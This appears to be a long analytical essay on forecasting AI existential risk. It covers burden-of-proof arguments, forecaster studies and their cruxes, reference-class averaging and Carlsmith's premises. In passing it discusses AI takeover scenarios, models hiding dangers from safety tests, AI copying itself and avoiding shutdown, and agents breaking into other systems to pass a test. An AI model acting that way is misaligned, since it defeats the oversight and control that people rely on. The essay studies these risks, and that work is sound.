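In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price complains that the journal *Nature* ignored this principle in 2023 when it urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that those who want to set the risk aside must meet a much higher standard than those who want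 to investigate it, though he doesn't claim to know how large the risk is.

His main precedent is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could cause the rubber seals to fail. Thiokol first recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual rule by making the engineers prove that it was unsafe to launch.

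NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per shuttle flight. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but if the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

To decide whether to delay, we need more than these probabilities. Delay is worth it if

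reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from disaster > cost of delay

If losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, waiting makes sense whenever it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 1,000. Someone who accepted the engineers' figure might then wait, while someone who accepted the managers' figure would launch. If the loss were a million times as bad, a delay that removed the risk would be worth it even on the managers' figure.

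Price suggests using the risk of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. The sceptical forecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which is 12,000 times higher, although they were forecasting the rest of the century rather than a single launch.

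One objection is that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. Price answers that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people often have to decide using rough expert judgement. Another objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is reasonable, but it makes the burden of action depend on belief again, because someone who thinks the experts' numbers are worthless still has no reason to favour caution. Delay is also justified only if it reduces the risk, and it might not if one company stops while its rivals carry on.

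### Restrictions that others have to accept

Narayanan and Kapoor do think the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy, and they assign the burden of proof differently. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* appeals to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. This would disadvantage the people and companies that benefit from these models because of a risk they may not believe in. Those who want restrictions therefore have to justify their risk estimates and answer the worry that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

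A commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. The commenter added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

The principle is good, but it protects the public as well as developers. A company that builds superhuman AI exposes everyone to a possible disaster, and many reasonable people reject the belief that this is safe. We ban drunk driving without requiring proof that a particular driver will crash. So both the government that restricts AI and the company that builds it owe the public a justification.

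### What a developer would have to show

In Shapira's 2025 debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark, a physicist, defended a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. He would have companies demonstrate safety to independent experts, as drug companies do. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that aviation regulators ask for specific facts about a plane's parts, such as what the turbine blades are made of, rather than proof that it won't crash. He said it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also fears that industries threatened by AI would use an AI regulator to block the technology.

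Ball would rely more on lawsuits after harm occurs. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case, but said he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would happen.

*Shifting the burden of proof* applies Tegmark's view to safety tests. Some people who work on these tests assume a model is safe if testers find nothing dangerous. The post objects that tests may miss dangers, especially if a model hides them, and that developers have more money and know their models better than outside testers. But it acknowledges that nobody has yet specified concretely what evidence would show beyond reasonable doubt that a model is safe. Until someone does, a strict requirement to prove safety would amount to a ban.

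Less strict versions can work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, even if most alerts turn out to be false alarms.

According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and that AI could pose a real threat in bioweapons research. But Ball also thinks democratic governments are meant to react to problems. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Ball said 0.01%, though according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Even that figure is 1,000 times Price's aviation limit. Ball and Price could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about who has to prove what. Reacting to problems also works only if people can still respond after the first serious failure.

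### What would count against each default

People can test a default more fairly if they say in advance what would count against it. Researchers could look for some of the observations below in today's models. Others would require a superhuman AI and could come too late to act on.

| Default | Outcome it makes ordinary | Outcome it makes extraordinary | Observation that would count most against it |
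|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | People keep control and correct faults as they appear | AI takes control everywhere and people never regain it | AI agents survive and gain resources outside their operators' reach for months, despite determined efforts to stop them |
| Displacement | AI takes over the important decisions, and people may die out | People keep lasting control over something that outthinks them | People repeatedly correct and shut down clearly superhuman systems that had a real chance to resist |
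| Random goals | AI has goals that conflict with human survival or control | Things go well although nobody solved the problem of choosing an AI's goals | Very capable systems keep to their intended goals in unfamiliar situations where they could gain power undetected |
| Human data | AI has a recognisably human character, including human faults | AI trained on human text has a wholly alien goal | A model consistently pursues a goal with no plausible human source, at the expense of its trained character |
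| Benevolence | AI finds better values and acts on them, with or without human control | A superhuman AI understands human suffering and causes it anyway | As models become more capable, with the same safety training, they reason better about ethics but do more harm when they expect no consequences |

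## What happened when forecasters with different defaults argued

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues paid 22 people who disagreed about the burden of proof to spend eight weeks trying to settle the question by arguing, but almost none of them changed their minds.

### The tournament of 2022

The study grew out of an earlier tournament that failed to resolve forecasters' disagreements about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament between June and October 2022, covering threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants included experts on these threats and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, but the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

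Scott Alexander suggested an innocent explanation in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. Many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and they may not have had enough time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the new study partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of argument

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned experts, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested many of these experts. Neither group is a representative sample of a wider population.

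Through April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned expert put in 31.

They were forecasting something very narrow. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. (The world economy was about $100 trillion at the time.)

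| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end of the debate, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried concerned expert. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 333 to about 208, but much of that drop had little to do with the debate. Six concerned experts lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited as a reason how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Only one of the six gave a reason close to a default, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

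The narrow definition explains some of the gap but not most of it. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list. That argument was that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have understood the concerned group's reasons better than its starting assumption.

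### Two starting points

In a chapter on disagreements that go beyond AI, Rosenberg and colleagues write that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely, while the concerned group began from the record of more intelligent species displacing others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but "they disagree about which claims are extraordinary". The extraordinary claim could be that AI will kill everyone, after humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that people will go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

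One concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure" reasoning. Sceptics listed the things that had to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants did the same with the things that had to go right for it to survive. With four such things, each with an independent 60% chance, the chance of extinction is 13% if extinction needs all four and 87% if survival does. Both calculations are correct, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which outcome is assumed to need the long list.

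The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics, who doubted that such arguments help predict the future. In 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, adds that the sceptics saw the world as more resilient and that the groups disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI.

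This part of the study matters most for default priors, but it is the least rigorous. Rosenberg and colleagues based it on what participants wrote and said, and call a detailed analysis beyond the scope of their project. They didn't measure anyone's default, or change it to see whether their forecast changed too. Another commenter wondered whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading, but the study's evidence isn't enough to tell.

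### Measuring a crux

A crux, in this study, is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The participants looked for ones that would be settled by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out the forecast for a "no", using the rule that

forecast now = P(yes) × forecast if yes + P(no) × forecast if no

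A good crux is a question whose answer has a decent chance of changing someone's forecast a lot. In one example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which would raise her forecast to 28%, so she should lower it to 15.7% if this doesn't happen.

The researchers looked at whether learning the answer to a question would bring a sceptic's and a concerned expert's views closer together. For all 121 such pairs, they compared the current gap between the two people's views with the gap expected once both knew the answer.

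Out of about 250 ideas, the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things in the wild: plan effectively how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. (The break-ins of July 2026 fit this description only in part, since neither company reported a model copying itself beyond its control.)

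Here is how it would affect Blake and Yael, the pair in the middle of the ranking.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the study combines into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than now. (The study's exact figure is 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

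For this pair, the gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing and Yael relaxes. A positive finding would push the two further apart.

That 5% partly reflects the choice of scale, though. After a positive finding, the median sceptic would go from about 0.1% to 1%, a Bayes factor of about 10, while the median concerned expert would stay at 25%. The ratio between their odds would fall from about 333 to 33, though the gap in percentage points would hardly change. So the typical sceptic was open to this kind of evidence but thought there was only a 1% chance of it turning up.

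Someone who starts at 0.1% can't expect their estimate to move much. They can assign at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

### Evidence that each side would interpret differently

The study also found that the answers to some widely debated questions would hardly affect people's forecasts. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned expert would change their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

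Ten of the 22 participants thought catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four expected no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Forecasters can interpret a question differently even when it is obvious which way the answer should move them. If they are told that an AI has resisted being shut down, one who already fears AI may picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality. They would then assign different Bayes factors to the same words. The earlier examples of updating assumed that people with different priors agree on how strong the evidence is, but here their priors seem to affect that too.

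For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds. The median sceptic would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median concerned expert would drop to 6% if three out of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered that question wouldn't change their estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was mostly because forecasters would take a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trusted as a sign that good evidence had turned up, rather than because they planned to copy their peers.

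These conditional forecasts are shaky. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, below where they had started. Their individual answers to this question ranged from 6% to 90%.

### More agreement over a thousand years

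The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
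| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row gives the study's headline figures, a 30% chance of a bad outcome for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. (Each number is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The groups agreed less than it seems, because they were worried about different things. The bad futures the sceptics foresaw were mostly ones that humanity survives. The sceptics' median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, their median was 4%, compared with 2% for the other group.

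Participants also estimated the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three sceptics said "never". So even the typical sceptic expected something like the displacement default eventually. The two groups disagreed mainly about when it would happen and what it would do to people.

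Doubts about whether powerful AI is possible don't explain the 405-year difference. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned expert 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people after that, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to deploy such systems widely. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a delay, but the sceptics' forecast implies one of about 350 years.

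### Who was right about AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checks the 2022 forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
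| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the results gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. That figure is too high, because all four results largely reflect the same fact, that language models improved very fast.

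Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The experts also expected faster change in climate technology, which made their forecasts less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. This is decent support for the sceptics' view that the world usually changes slowly, but AI was the field where that view was least accurate.

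More recent forecasts of AI progress have been mixed in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most of the benchmarks it checked, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) suggests that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

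Experts and superforecasters disagree less in newer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents a panel the Institute surveys repeatedly, reports few differences between their predictions. Where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress. The 2023 forecasts came from different people, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the sceptics changed their minds.

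### Why this doesn't settle the outcome

Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed about whether it would want to do things that kill people, whether it could kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time. The experts' better record on AI progress is therefore a weaker reason to side with them than if the dispute had been mainly about how capable AI would become. For example, an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is about as likely whether AI later turns out to be hostile, obedient or kind, so its Bayes factor on that question is close to 1.

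Fast progress weakens one of the sceptics' premises. If AI displaces humans in 2060 instead of 2450, some of the risk that sceptics placed in later centuries belongs in this one. How much risk moves depends on why they expected the delay to help. If extra time lets people learn to control AI, losing that time also raises the total risk. But a sceptic who thinks killing everyone is extremely hard could accept the earlier date and still give extinction a very low probability.

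We can't use forecasting records to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust either. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of existential risk. A commenter on the 2023 study argued that if a long, complicated argument fails to persuade people with excellent records, it probably isn't good enough. That is a sensible rule in general, but superforecasters earned those records mostly on political questions, and in one large project the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

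Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't do much to settle the disagreement. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the risk would be about 0.29% a year. A year without catastrophe would then favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.003, and reaching 2050 without one would favour them by about 1.08. If the danger begins only when superhuman AI arrives, safe years before then are even weaker evidence.

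## Combining the reference classes into one probability

We can't tell from forecasters' records which default is right, and eight weeks of argument changed almost nobody's mind. One compromise is to use several reference classes at once, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommends in remarks quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023). If the statistics for the different classes tend to agree, he says, the answer is probably more or less right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking". For superhuman AI, the classes give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

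### Freitas-Groff's combined estimate

Freitas-Groff thinks he was the first to try this for superhuman AI. Besides earlier inventions and newly arrived species, he used three more classes to estimate the chance of extinction:

- known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and bioterrorism
- harm from existing AI systems
- serious defects in products such as cars and medicines

He includes the known threats because the case for extinction from AI consists almost entirely of arguments, which makes it seem natural to compare AI with other things that people have argued could kill everyone. He expects this class to give too low a figure, since killing everyone by accident is hard and an AI might do it on purpose. Although manufacturers recall more than half of all car models within 50 years, he finds product defects much less informative because a fault such as a bad seat belt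 has little in common with a hostile AI.

The table shows his average for each class over the first 50 years of superhuman AI. The geometric mean, which I explain below, gives much more influence to very small figures.

| Reference class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
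| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Freitas-Groff started by weighting the figures equally, then gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another and made some adjustments by intuition. He gave the most weight to the species class, followed by known threats, and far less to the rest. He thinks the chance of human extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how someone chooses and combines the figures.

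Most of the 3.75% must come from the species class, because the known threats add almost nothing and the other classes have little weight. Freitas-Groff says that the more we rely on what humans did to animals, the more we should worry about AI. So anyone who rejects the comparison with gorillas will also reject most of his average.

He also estimated how much of the resources now available to humans an AI would control. His estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. He based them on the share of resources that humans have taken from other species, the share held by governments and companies, forecasts of how much work AI will automate, and how often major inventions have transformed the world.

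These figures are much higher than the ones for extinction, partly because a newcomer can take a great deal without killing everyone, as humans have taken a great deal from most other mammals without wiping them out. Governments and companies control a large share of the world's wealth without having wiped out humanity. Asteroids, which lower the extinction figure, don't control anything.

The two estimates also measure different things, since the extinction figure is a probability and the control figure is mostly a share. An AI that was certain to control a fifth of the economy and an AI with a one in five chance of controlling all of it would both count as 20%. People might also still direct much of the work that AI had automated. Freitas-Groff points out that AI control in his sense could even be good for humanity, so 16% and 26% aren't estimates of the chance of disempowerment. He expects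 the total existential risk to lie between his extinction and control figures.

The 26% looks doubtful in any case. It is his geometric mean for the share that AI would control in its first 50 years, but his geometric mean for the share it would eventually control is only 3.3%. It makes little sense for AI to control less in the long run, so there may be a mistake in his calculations. The arithmetic means, 16% in 50 years and 33% eventually, are consistent with each other, but I wouldn't rely on them too heavily either, because his average for automation, 30.5%, is lower than all seven estimates he lists for it.

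### Two ways to average

His two means for extinction differ by a factor of more than 100, although they summarise the same data. An invented example with round numbers shows why. Suppose four of the defaults give these chances of extinction from superhuman AI, and we weight them equally.

| Default | Chance of extinction | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1% | 1 to 99 |
| Displacement | 30% | 3 to 7 |
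| Human data | 5% | 1 to 19 |
| Random goals | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The arithmetic mean adds the four probabilities and divides by four, which gives 31.5%. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the fourth root:

(1/99 × 3/7 × 1/19 × 9/1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.213

Odds of 0.213 to 1 are a probability of about 17.5%.

If we leave out the random-goals default, the arithmetic mean falls to 12% and the geometric mean to about 5.8%. If we keep it and add the benevolence default at 2%, the means are 25.6% and about 12%. So what we include matters at least as much as how we average.

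Very small figures affect the geometric mean far more than the arithmetic mean. If the technology default gave 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 31.5% to 31.3%, but the geometric mean would fall from 17.5% to 6.3%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaced each of the several zeros in his data with the next smallest figure, but the tiny probabilities for asteroids and exploding stars still lowered his geometric mean to 0.03%.

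Arithmetic averaging is right if exactly one of the estimates is correct and we don't know which. Suppose one field guide implies a 90% chance that a mushroom is deadly and another implies one in a million. If each book is equally likely to be the reliable one, the chance that the mushroom is deadly is about 45%. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 0.3%, which greatly understates the danger.

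The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert gives a claim a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is about 3.2%. The post recommends the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean makes more sense when several well-informed people have considered the same question and each knows something the others don't. If the second expert said 0.01% instead of 1%, she would presumably have a good reason for being so confident. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.5% to 5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 3.2% to 0.3%. The geometric mean of odds also beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, which pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions.

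But the arithmetic mean seems the better of the two rules here, so Freitas-Groff's 4% is easier to defend than his 0.03%. One reason is that reference classes are not forecasters. An astronomer who counts asteroids hasn't considered superhuman AI and concluded that it is safe, so her tiny figure shouldn't dominate the combined probability. The other is that the five defaults are more like rival theories of what will happen. The arithmetic mean still assumes that exactly one default is right and that each one's weight is the probability that it is right.

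### Letting evidence change the weights

If the weights are probabilities, they should change as evidence comes in. The rule is to multiply each default's weight by the chance it gave to what has actually happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

new weight = old weight × chance given to the evidence / total for all defaults

The evidence so far might be that AI models mostly act like human characters, that some agents have broken into other companies' systems to pass a test, and that people have stopped them. The calculation below uses invented figures for how likely this evidence would be under each default.

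| Default | Old weight | Chance given to the evidence | New weight | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 25% | 15% | 20% | 1% |
| Displacement | 25% | 20% | 26.7% | 30% |
| Human data | 25% | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Random goals | 25% | 10% | 13.3% | 90% |

The weighted average falls from 31.5% to about 22%, mainly because the random-goals default has lost nearly half of its weight.

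Its supporters would object to the 10%. They can say they always expected weak systems to behave fairly well, since such systems have little to gain from resisting people. If they are right and the figure should be 30%, the average rises to about 36.5%. So the same evidence could raise or lower the average, depending on what each default really predicted.

The calculation also leaves the estimated probability of extinction under each default unchanged. But someone who expects displacement might learn from the break-ins that it will be easier or harder to resist than they thought, and change their 30% as well.

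With the arithmetic mean, the order of averaging and updating changes the answer unless we reweight the experts. Suppose the two experts start at 10% and 1%, and the invented finding from earlier turns up, which had a 60% chance of happening before a catastrophe and a 15% chance otherwise. If we average first and then update, we get 18.9%. If each expert updates first and we then average, we get 17.3%. The results differ because the more worried expert gave the finding a higher chance, 19.5% against about 15.5%, and so should get more weight afterwards. With that adjustment, we get 18.9% either way. The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer in either order without reweighting. Some people see this as its main theoretical advantage, but it also means that the expert who predicted better never gains weight.

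We can't use evidence to update the weight of a reference class that yields no predictions. The share of large mammals that died out after humans arrived doesn't imply anything about how AI agents should behave in 2026, so their behavior can't raise or lower the weight of that class. We first have to turn the class into a theory about AI, such as "more capable agents take resources from less capable ones whenever they can". Someone who accepts the animal data could still reject that theory.

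### Putting the defaults in sequence

Averaging also treats the defaults as competing answers to one question, but they partly answer different questions. The displacement default is mainly about who would have power. The random-goals and human-data defaults are about what an AI would want, and the technology default is largely about whether people would correct it in time. Someone can believe both that a superhuman AI could defeat us and that it wouldn't want to, so they have no reason to split their belief between the two.

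We can instead treat the questions as a series of steps, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The small tree below uses invented numbers and starts from a world in which superhuman AI exists.

```
superhuman AI exists
  |
  +-- AI could not take control (40%)
  |
  +-- AI could take control (60%)
        |
        +-- its goals fit with human control (60%)
        |
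        +-- its goals conflict with human control (40%)
              |
              +-- people correct it in time (50%)
              |
              +-- people do not correct it in time (50%)
                    |
                    +-- humans die out (30%)
                    |
                    +-- humans survive without control (70%)
```

To find the chance that people lose control, we multiply along the branch:

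0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%

Multiplying by the last step gives a 3.6% chance of extinction and an 8.4% chance that humans survive but lose control. The 8.4% includes both disempowerment and good futures in which humans are no longer in control. The benevolence default matters most at this step, since an AI with better values than ours might still take charge.

The next table gives invented numbers for three people with different combinations of defaults.

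| | Technology | Displacement and human data | Displacement and random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take control | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Its goals conflict with human control | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| People do not correct it in time | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| People lose control | 0.4% | 9% | 73% |

The second and third people agree completely about the gorillas, but one puts the risk at 9% and the other at 73%. The tree, unlike an average, shows that they would learn little from another argument about mammoths and more from evidence about what training does to an AI's goals.

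### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report, which produced the 5% estimate mentioned earlier, uses a longer chain of the same kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would allow them to do. His premises are that, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
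3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause a lot of damage, more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

His original probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. If we assume superhuman AI exists, as the small tree does, we can mostly set aside the first two premises, and the other four multiply to about 10%.

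Premises 3 and 4 correspond roughly to the question of what the AI wants. They also require somebody to choose to use a flawed system, a step that the tree leaves out. Premise 5 combines the questions about power and correction. The benevolence default would count against premise 6, because if powerful AI systems all came to share the right values, losing control to them might not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith doesn't find this reassuring. He points out that if we program an AI to lose at chess, making it cleverer won't lead it to see that it ought to win.

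His reviewers often disagreed with his numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns his argument into an interactive model, gives their median estimate as 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers wouldn't give numbers for every premise because they didn't accept how he had divided the question.

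### How extra steps lower the answer

The main danger of this method is that adding steps tends to lower the result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people will lose control of superhuman AI. If we ask them to break this into five steps, they might give each step 70%, which sounds high, but the product is only 17%. To get back to 50%, they would have to give each step about 87%.

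This happens because people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have really taken place, so they tend to answer as if they were still in today's world. When we ask whether people would fail to correct an AI, we are supposed to picture a world where the AI already has dangerous goals and the ability to act on them, and where earlier safeguards have presumably failed. That should often make us more pessimistic about the next step. Carlsmith acknowledged the worry that arguments with many steps can bias people, and added an appendix to guard against it.

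A chain also covers only one route to disaster. For example, the small tree leaves out people using an obedient AI to seize power, and people gradually losing influence without any AI fighting anyone. Each missing route makes the total too low.

We could avoid some of these problems by using fewer steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests reducing Carlsmith's six premises to three: whether such AI arrives, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI takes over. We could also build the opposite chain, from the things that must go right for people to stay in control, and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If someone gets 17% for disaster and 17% for success, at least one of their chains is wrong. People who list what must go right tend to underestimate the chance of success, because they forget that humanity might get through without a plan.

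When we aren't sure of the probability of each step, we should base decisions on the mean of the possible products, not the median. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and we think the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean of these four products is 25%, the same as if we had used 50% for both steps, but the median is only 9%. Using the median would make the disaster look less likely just because we were less certain about each step.

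In the interactive model, adding this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's original estimates cut the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean. If we instead describe survival as the outcome that requires every step to happen, uncertainty seems to make disaster more likely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rightly treats both effects as illusions.

### Reference class tennis

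Some people think the exercise goes wrong at the choice of reference classes, before anyone calculates an average. Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for this problem. One side says that AI obviously belongs with past technologies, the other says that it obviously belongs with the arrival of a more capable species, and both keep repeating their claims.

The case for using reference classes comes largely from experiments on planning. The forum's entry on the *inside outside view* describes one in which students predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first visualised how, where and when they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. The others expected to finish four days before, and both groups actually finished three days before. They would have done better to ignore their plans and ask when people like them usually finish.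 The economist Robin Hanson concludes that we should also forecast the distant future by finding similar past cases rather than by picturing what might happen.

Yudkowsky answers that one Christmas is much like another, whereas superhuman AI is less like anything in the proposed classes than those things are like each other. This is a good objection to treating a base rate as the final answer. But it doesn't show that detailed arguments about AI are more reliable, since people's detailed plans for their Christmas shopping also seemed convincing to them.

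Freitas-Groff finds the charge of reference class tennis informative but "not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them at least shows which ones people have to rely on to reach a high or low probability. He thinks reference classes should be the start of a conversation. His results partly support him, because they show how much the probability depends on the comparison with other species, but they don't show how seriously to take that comparison.

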